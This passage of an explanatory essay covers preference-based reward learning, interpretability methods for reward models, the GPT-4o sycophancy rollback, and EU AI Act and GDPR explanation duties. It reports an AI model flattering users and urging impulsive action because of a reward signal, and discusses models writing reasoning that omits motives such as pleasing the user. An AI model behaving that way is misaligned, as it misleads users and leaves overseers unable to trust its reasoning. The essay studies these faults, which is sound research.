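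An experiment with real annotators would be fairly simple to set up on the platform. Half the annotators would see explanations and half wouldn't, and the researchers would compare the agents trained on each group's choices. They should probably also check whether an explanation makes annotators approve of bad behaviour because the stated reason sounds sensible.

Developers could also try to correct a reward function without explaining it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. This could be useful for a reward function that a programmer wrote by hand. A good score is less reassuring for a reward model trained to match preferences, since the feeding robot's faulty reward model also predicted choices well.

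### Deciding when to rely on it

A doctor who uses the knee agent usually can't retrain it, but has to decide whether to follow each recommendation. Suppose the agent is right about 80 patients out of 100. A doctor who always follows it will also be right about 80. If explanations help the doctor catch 10 of the 20 mistakes, at the price of rejecting 4 good recommendations, the doctor will be right about 86. If they lead the doctor to reject 15 good recommendations instead, the total falls to 75. (This assumes that the doctor makes the right choice whenever the agent is wrong.)

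A study of reliance therefore has to include cases where the agent is wrong and count both kinds of error. Asking doctors how much they trust the agent is not enough, because an explanation that persuaded them to follow every recommendation would raise their trust and leave the total at 80.

The Ms. Pacman results are discouraging, even though nobody in that study had to rely on the agent. A doctor as overconfident as those participants would follow bad recommendations because the reasons given for them seemed clear. The videos at least gave people some idea of when their own judgments were likely to be right.

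*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a study of 286 people who worked with automated agents and received different kinds of explanation or none. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the agent's output, did well, but the agent's confidence scores did not. The hospital's answer about the tiler's blood sugar is a counterfactual explanation. It might help her doctor notice that the agent was using an old blood test, but not that the agent gave little weight to kneeling.

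### Contesting a decision

Being able to challenge a decision has moral value of its own, but whether an explanation helps people do it is a practical question. An explanation that helps the doctor may not help the tiler, because the tiler sees only her own case and can't learn when the agent tends to go wrong by looking at a hundred others.

A good test would give some patients sound recommendations and others faulty ones, such as one that ignores the patient's work. Suppose 60 of 100 patients object to the faulty recommendations and 55 of 100 to the sound ones. The explanations would have produced many complaints but hardly helped patients tell good decisions from bad. The researchers would also need to record why patients objected and whether a reviewer changed the faulty decisions. A patient who wrongly thinks she has understood may never complain, so overconfidence could make an appeals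 process seem little needed.

Participants in the Ms. Pacman, grid and robot-arm experiments had no decision to appeal. They also had to learn about the agent's behaviour or its reward function, while the tiler may find simpler facts about its training more useful. She can object that the histories stopped after a year without interpreting a saliency map. The hospital could use a leaflet and a short questionnaire to test whether patients would see why that fact matters without a doctor pointing it out.

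## What inspection finds in the preference training of language models

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

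### How ChatGPT came to flatter people

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users who click thumbs-up are rating one response rather than choosing between two, but they are still expressing a preference that the model learns to satisfy.

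OpenAI's early assessment is that the reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with several other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the thumbs signal probably increased the flattery.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. With made-up numbers, the primary signal gives a candid response 3 and a flattering one 2, while the thumbs signal gives them 1 and 3. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.25, the candid response wins by 3.25 to 2.75. If it has a weight of 1, the flattering response wins by 5 to 4. A developer who examined the two signals separately would also need to know the weights to tell which response would win.

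The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it in its launch process. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The knee hospital would have the same problem if it relied on its original twelve clinicians to test its agent.

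OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether inspecting the reward signal would have revealed the fault. A developer who looked at what earned a thumbs-up would probably have noticed that agreement helped, but would also have needed to examine the combined reward. It would have been easier to write a hundred pairs of candid and flattering responses and see which ones the combined reward scored higher. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, so they could have thought of this test without interpreting anything. London could fairly cite the incident as a case for better testing. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block launches over bad behaviour even when users' reactions look good.

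Inspection has more to offer when nobody has thought of the fault yet.

### Finding patterns in people's choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that looks for patterns in preference data without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. It has three steps:

1. **Find how the responses differ.** An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's captures how the two differ, but in a form nobody can read. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such numbers as a few active features, reduces them to 32 features. On average, only four are active for any one pair.
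2. **Name the features.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with its values.
3. **Estimate each feature's effect.** A statistical model predicts people's choices from the feature and from the difference in length between the responses. It includes length because people often prefer longer responses, and the researchers wanted to know what else mattered.

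The formula in the third step is close to the Bradley–Terry one:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)))

The algorithm estimates α, β and γ from the choices. If β is 0.5 and the responses are otherwise evenly matched, one extra unit of the feature in the first response raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 62%.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. LMArena is a website where visitors vote between the responses of two chatbots. Anthropic collected the judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations that touched on the participants' values. The Reddit dataset uses upvotes on comments, and the other two, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture, are collections for training language models. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such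 as maths problems.

The table shows some of the features they found. The last column gives the change in a response's predicted win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
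| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The LMArena result on refusals is the most worrying. In examples where this feature was strong, the researchers found responses that rightly refused toxic requests, paired with responses that often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Annotators for HH-RLHF had the opposite preference, so developers who combine the two datasets, as they often do, may be training a model on contradictory goals.

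### Are the named features the real reasons?

Several checks supported the feature descriptions. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset had descriptions that significantly predicted their values. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model judged that the annotator's explanation matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

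The named features don't fully account for the choices, though. On a measure of prediction where guessing scores 0.5, they averaged 0.672, while a neural reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. The reward model therefore picks up patterns that the features miss, and some of those patterns could be faults.

A correct description of a preference can also suggest the wrong reason for it. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result and concluded that the annotators probably disliked these responses because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. The result probably doesn't mean that the annotators don't care about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as being on the political left or in the centre. The researchers acknowledge that their features only correlate with choices, but a reward model can learn a correlation whatever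 the reasons behind it, so it might still penalise sustainability when a user asks about it.

The first two steps don't use people's choices, so developers can use them to find out what a dataset can measure before paying annotators. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but the responses in PRISM differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content. This is probably because PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and Community Alignment's came from one model prompted for responses with diverse values. The hospital could use a similar check to see whether its pairs of patient histories differ in anything related to kneeling. It would also have to look for what is missing, because no feature would show that every history stops after a year.

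Movva and colleagues also tried to correct the votes against refusals. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on other kinds of questions didn't change significantly.

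Changing the pairs that the feature identified changed what the reward model learned, which is strong evidence that those pairs mattered. But the new reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, although random guessing would get 75% wrong. The researchers measured the reward model's judgments, not a chatbot's behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much safer a chatbot trained with that reward model would be.

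Swapping the labels also overrules the people who voted. That seems justified when they voted for a response that helps with a crime, but the relabelled data then records the researchers' judgment about what a safe chatbot should do rather than what people preferred. Anyone who asks whose preferences the chatbot learned should be told about the change.

Some disagreements, such as those about formatting, are less serious. The method estimates that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, though most people in the dataset strongly prefer lists. Giving each annotator a separate weight for this one feature improved predictions slightly. A developer could let people personalise formatting in this way without also tailoring answers to their politics.

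### Turning choices into written principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, skip the features and go from choices to sentences. They reverse Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which goes from principles to choices, by looking for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices as the annotators:

1. A language model reads each pair and the annotator's choice, then suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
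2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to predict the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

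For example, a principle that gives 30 correct votes and 10 incorrect ones scores 20, and would rank above one that gives 12 correct votes and no incorrect ones. The ranking therefore favours broad principles.

The researchers test a list of principles by giving it to a language model and counting how often the model's choices match the annotators'. But on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them. It already had similar preferences, so high agreement wouldn't show that the principles had affected its choices.

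The researchers therefore reversed all the choices, so that the worse response counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices only 27% of the time by default, but 66% of the time when given principles derived from 65 of them. On a larger sample, the principles raised agreement from 34% to 61%. This is much better evidence that the principles contain information about the data.

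How well the principles work depends on which model applies them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance on the reversed choices with the same principles that had worked for GPT-4o. Even for GPT-4o, about a third of the choices didn't fit. Findeis and colleagues call the principles a "lossy" summary and point out that other lists could summarise the same choices. So a list can accurately describe patterns in the data and still be wrong about why the annotators chose as they did.

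In an earlier version of their paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features or principles from each. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be vaguer, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", which could describe almost any good answer. None of the principles for LMArena mentioned the preference for unsafe responses. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods, but the omission is still serious, because a developer who relied on the principles alone could have trained on the LMArena votes without noticing that preference.

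### A reward model built from named features

Describing the data doesn't show what a particular reward model learned from it. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model and call the result SARM.

A reward model for text is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a score instead of words. Zhang and colleagues started with Llama 3, a family of open language models from Meta, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal numbers halfway through the network. They then replaced the upper half of the network with the autoencoder and gave each feature an adjustable weight. Finally, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit these weights and the lower half of the network to about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder fixed.

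The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + …

Here z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its weight. The smaller version of the model has about 49,000 features, and at most 144 of them can be active for one response. GPT-4o named the features from passages that activated them.

One feature, which the researchers label "ethical considerations", has a weight of 7.06 ten-thousandths, and another, labeled "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −8.77 ten-thousandths. If a response activated them with strengths of 10 and 2, together they would add 70.6 − 17.5 = 53.1 ten-thousandths to its reward.

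The sum is completely faithful because it is the calculation that produces the reward, but the feature names are less reliable. The passages that activated "ethical considerations" include an offer to answer any other questions, which has little to do with ethics. Those that activated "derogatory and offensive" include a fairly mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. GPT-4o still described both patterns as having no clear or significant exceptions. If a chatbot learned to end every response with an offer of further help, it might appear ethical in the explanation.

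Zhang and colleagues recognise that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts. Someone who wants to understand a single score may also have to read 144 contributions, and people in Sanneman and Shah's experiments already found longer lists of features harder to use.

Readability didn't seem to reduce accuracy. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and several larger open reward models. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the trained features helped. The two smaller SARM models scored 62.5 and 64.2.

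The researchers also tested whether they could adjust the reward model through its features. They found the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety questions went up, and other scores hardly changed. This shows that the feature was active mostly on good responses to safety questions, since raising its weight changes the score of any response that activates it.

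They didn't train a language model on SARM's rewards. The benchmark score doesn't show that a chatbot trained with SARM would behave well, because accurate predictions of people's choices don't guarantee good behaviour, as with Tien and colleagues' feeding robot. If the chatbot behaved badly, a developer could at least look up which features were earning the reward.

### Tracing a bad response to earlier choices

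Developers can also start from something a chatbot did wrong and look for the choices that led to it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method for this.

A reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum of internal numbers. Liu and colleagues represent the bad response by those numbers, and each training comparison by the preferred response's numbers minus the rejected response's. An algorithm then adds comparisons one at a time, starting with the most similar, until some weighted average of them matches the bad response's numbers. If no average of the training comparisons can match those numbers exactly, the algorithm aims for the closest match possible.

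Suppose the bad response has a reward of 2. The algorithm might reproduce it from two comparisons, giving the first a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25. If the reward model scored the preferred response higher by 2.4 in the first and 0.8 in the second, the weighted average is 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 2, so the two comparisons appear to explain the reward exactly.

But the match doesn't establish that the reward would have been lower without those two comparisons. The last step is a weighted sum, so the arithmetic would work for any comparisons that average out to the right numbers, including ones the reward model never saw in training. To find out what the reward would have been without the two comparisons, a developer would have to retrain the reward model without them, which is expensive.

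Liu and colleagues instead judged the explanations by whether acting on them helped. They partly reversed the reward model's training on the comparisons they had identified, then trained the chatbot further on the prompts it had answered badly. A penalty kept its behaviour on other prompts close to what it had been.

They tried this on dialogue and summarisation, with language models of up to seven billion parameters. In one dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred the original chatbot's responses to those of a model without preference training 68.0% of the time. After the correction, the figure rose to 78.5%. On the prompts that had gone badly, GPT-4 preferred the corrected chatbots to the originals in 73% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

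Unlike the work on named features, this experiment changed how language models responded, which is an important advantage, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations were right. The corrected chatbots had extra training on the prompts that had gone badly, which might have helped no matter which comparisons the researchers chose to unlearn. In the main experiments, they compared the corrected chatbots with ordinary RLHF. Comparing them with chatbots corrected by unlearning the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would test the explanations better.

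The comparisons the method identifies may not be mistakes, either. An annotator who chose a short answer to a simple question wasn't wrong, even if the chatbot later gave a short answer to a difficult one. Liu and colleagues note that a choice can mislead the model on one prompt and help it on others. The gains from unlearning were smaller across all the prompts than on the ones that had gone badly, which they think may be because responses to other prompts got slightly worse. A developer should therefore read the comparisons before unlearning them.

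### What a readable reward doesn't explain

Even a perfect account of the reward would leave much of a chatbot's behaviour unexplained. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The reward signals that had trained the model were the same as before. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

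The language model may also have learned something narrower or broader than what the reward favoured. If a reward model rewards admissions of uncertainty, a chatbot might learn to recognise when it doesn't know something, or it might learn to add "I could be wrong" to every answer. Both would earn the reward, at least for a while. A developer who inspects the reward model could spot the second possibility but couldn't tell from it which of the two the chatbot had learned.

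Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can be an incomplete explanation of the policy. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan and mentions that she loves it. The chatbot's written reasoning discusses costs and competitors, then concludes that the plan is strong. A developer could test whether her opinion affected the answer by submitting the same plan with a note saying that she has doubts about it. If the chatbot now concludes that the plan is weak, her opinion did affect the answer, and if neither piece of reasoning mentions her opinion, both left out something that mattered.

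Preference training could make this problem worse. If annotators see the reasoning and reward the parts they like, the model learns to write reasoning that people approve of. The reasoning might become clearer, but the model could also learn to leave out considerations that would look bad, such as wanting to please the user.

Written reasoning may also become less useful to developers. If further training led a model to write shorter or vaguer reasoning, its answers might be just as good, but developers would have less to check. A readable reward model could still help developers see what training had encouraged, but it couldn't replace a record of why the model gave a particular answer.

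## What official guidelines and European law require

Developers can choose how much of this inspection to do unless the law sets a requirement. Zhang and Kashima based their claim that interpretability is mandatory for ethical AI largely on the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. That proposal became the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act requires a lot of documentation and some explanations, but it doesn't require anyone to build a model that people can read.

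### What the guidelines ask for

In 2019, the Commission's expert group on AI, which included Floridi, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group made explicability one of its four principles and wrote that people should be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever an AI system significantly affects their lives. It accepted that developers can't always explain why a model produced a particular output. For such models it suggested other measures, such as keeping records of how the system works, letting auditors examine it, and being open about what it can and can't do. The group wrote that how much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be.

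The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in the same year and revised them in 2024. They call for plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful". Without that exception, they also call for information that lets people challenge an output that harms them. If the hospital can't work out why its agent advised against surgery, it could say that an explanation wasn't feasible. It would still owe the tiler information for challenging the advice, such as the one-year limit on the histories.

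UNESCO's member states went furthest in their 2021 recommendation. They said explainability includes understanding how each building block of an algorithm works and contributes to the result. A reward model is a building block of the agent, so this comes close to recommending a readable reward model. But they wrote that the level of explainability should suit the context, and that it may have to give way to privacy or safety.

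All three documents favour explaining decisions, though none is legally binding. The expert group accepts documentation and audits for decisions that nobody can explain. Only UNESCO's document comes close to demanding readable models.

### What changed between the proposal and the law

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Many medical devices need such an assessment. Other systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring.

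The transparency rule that Zhang and Kashima had in mind is Article 13, which changed little between the 2021 proposal and the final law. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The 2021 proposal called these organisations "users", a term that did not include patients. So neither version of the rule would give the tiler an explanation.

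artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the purpose of the rule as helping deployers to understand how the system works and to meet their own obligations. Developers also have to supply instructions for use. These cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its training data. They must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which would be an odd qualification if every system had to have that ability. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques as a way to comply. That can include post hoc explanations, so a developer doesn't need an intrinsically interpretable model.

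Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The proposal would have required them to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, but the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so the original wording might have ruled out many systems that the Act now allows.

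Article 14 also makes the research on explanations legally relevant. If doctors who relied on an AI system's explanations were as confident and as wrong as the people who read descriptions of Ms. Pacman's next move, it would be hard to argue that the explanations enabled the doctors to interpret the system's output correctly.

On one point, the law moved towards Zhang and Kashima's view. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission left a right to explanation out of its initial proposal. The Act now has one in Article 86. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the conditions:

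- A deployer made a decision on the basis of output from a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A deployer could provide both without describing what happens inside the model. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanations must also enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively (BEUC, 2026). This is a sensible reading of "meaningful", though the article doesn't mention challenges.

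### Documenting what the agent optimises

For PbRL, the most interesting duty is in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation that developers of high-risk systems must write. According to a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for".

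A programmer who wrote a reward function by hand could simply paste it in. The hospital could write any of these sentences about its knee agent:

- "The agent maximises the output of a neural network trained on clinicians' choices."
- "The agent aims for the outcomes that clinicians prefer."
- "The agent mainly reduces pain and complications within a year of treatment, and gives almost no weight to kneeling."

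The first is true, but an inspector would learn almost nothing about knees from it. The second describes what the hospital hoped for, and only the third describes what the agent learned. The hospital can't write the third without inspecting the reward model or testing the agent thoroughly.

The word "designed" suggests that the second sentence might be enough. The feeding robot's developers could have written in good faith that they designed it to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth, even though the learned reward favoured moving the spoon past it. Annex IV also requires a description of the relevance of the different parameters, which might mean something like the third sentence if "parameters" includes inputs such as blood sugar. If "parameters" means the numbers inside a neural network, a useful description of their relevance is close to impossible.

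The documentation must also cover where the training data came from and, where relevant, how people labelled it. In PbRL the labels are the annotators' choices, so the hospital would have to describe how it collected them. To do this properly, it would probably have to state that it asked eight physicians and four surgeons but no patients.

Public authorities and the bodies that assess products before sale can read all this documentation, but patients have no right under Annex IV to see it.

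When a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office now supervises the chatbot and can order the company to provide access to it and explain it. The Office could therefore require OpenAI to explain how it weighted the thumbs-up signal, though an ordinary user couldn't.

### The dates now in force

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Articles 13 and 14 and the technical documentation requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

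The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 86. But for products under Annex I, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people at least as well. In those cases it can limit some of the AI Act's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, as long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall. So the rules for medical AI may change before they apply.

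Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, its original date, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. In practice, it's hard to see who could use it yet. The right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027.

Article 111 adds a further obstacle. If a high-risk system was already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply in December 2027, the Act binds its operators only if somebody significantly changes its design after that. This exemption covers any Annex III system in use in October 2026. A court might read the Act more generously, but someone whom an algorithm turned down for a job this autumn can't count on Article 86.

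### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for instance when the person explicitly consents, but the conditions are stricter for health data. When an organisation makes such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

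Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to enough explanation to understand and challenge the decision.

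The judgment, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, requires an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this means explaining the procedure and principles rather than disclosing the algorithm. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine the information in private.

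This means that publishing a model isn't enough to explain it. A customer given 130 coefficients would have complete information but probably still wouldn't know why the company had refused her. The Court suggested that it might help to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The hospital's answer about the tiler's blood sugar is an explanation of this kind.

The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, so a hospital whose software wrongly named blood sugar as the reason would not have complied, even if the tiler was satisfied. The full judgment, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), lists the accuracy of the information among the issues in the case.

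### What the knee hospital would have to do

Suppose the hospital is in the EU. It built the agent and also uses it, so it has the duties of both a developer and a deployer. Software that recommends treatment is normally a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make the agent high-risk under Annex I. (EU law exempts some devices that a hospital makes only for its own patients. An exempt agent might not be high-risk at all, so assume that this one isn't exempt.)

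| Who receives the information | What it covers | Legal basis | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors and authorities | What the hospital designed the agent to optimise, and how it collected the clinicians' choices | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | From 2 August 2028 |
| Doctors who use the agent | How to interpret its recommendations, its limits and how to override it | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 August 2028 |
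| The tiler | The logic behind the recommendation | GDPR, Article 15 | Now, if the decision counts as automated |
| The tiler | The agent's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Only if the agent also falls under Annex III |

The AI Act's right to explanation (last row) covers someone refused a loan but probably doesn't cover a patient refused a knee replacement. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, so the tiler might have the right if a public hospital used the agent to decide who gets an operation. She probably doesn't have it if the agent only advises her doctor on treatment. The same limit applies to the simpler duty, described by the law firm Taylor Wessing, to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

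Under the GDPR, the tiler's right to an explanation depends on her doctor's role in the decision. If the doctor seriously considered her case, the decision wasn't solely automated. But in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the CJEU interpreted Article 22 broadly. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it. If this reasoning carries over to hospitals, Article 22 would cover the agent's recommendations when a doctor nearly always follows them. The tiler may therefore have a stronger right to an explanation if her doctor barely thought about the recommendation.

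The hospital could probably do all this with a reward model that nobody can read. Article 13 concerns the system's output, which here is a recommendation. The reward model produced scores during training, and the hospital may no longer run it. The hospital could give the tiler a true answer about blood sugar without reading a neural network, by changing one value at a time in her records and seeing whether the recommendation changes. It could meet Article 14 by training its doctors and publishing the agent's error rates.

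A readable reward model would make some of these requirements easier to meet, especially giving a useful statement of what the agent optimises. But a hospital with a clear reward tree would still break the rules if it kept no record of how it collected the choices, or if its doctors could not override the agent.

The tiler also might not learn the two facts most useful to her, that the histories stopped after a year and that kneeling hardly counted. The first belongs in the instructions and the technical documentation, but those go to doctors and authorities. Her own right under the GDPR concerns how the agent used her data, and a hospital could plausibly satisfy it by telling her about blood sugar. She depends on her doctor to pass on the rest. National rules on informed consent may require the doctor to discuss what matters to her, but the doctor can only do so after reading the instructions.

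### Legal and moral duties

If "mandatory" means legally required, Zhang and Kashima's premise is too strong. The EU AI Act requires transparency for high-risk systems, but most of that requirement hasn't taken effect yet. The Act doesn't require readable reward models, and its high-risk rules don't cover agents that play Atari games or do backflips.

They may have meant "mandatory" morally. Many details of the law have little to do with what people are owed. For example, the tiler falls outside Article 86 mainly because the EU regulates medical devices as products, yet a decision about a knee can matter as much as a decision about a loan. Vredenburgh's moral right to explanation would cover both decisions.

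The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to a private hospital that starts using the agent in September 2028, but not to one that starts in July 2028 and never significantly changes the agent's design. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in either case. If the hospital that started in July later realised that one-year histories were too short and retrained the agent on five-year histories, that might count as a significant change and make the rules apply, so the hospital would have a legal reason not to fix the fault. Its patients would have the same moral claim to be told about the one-year limit whichever month it started.
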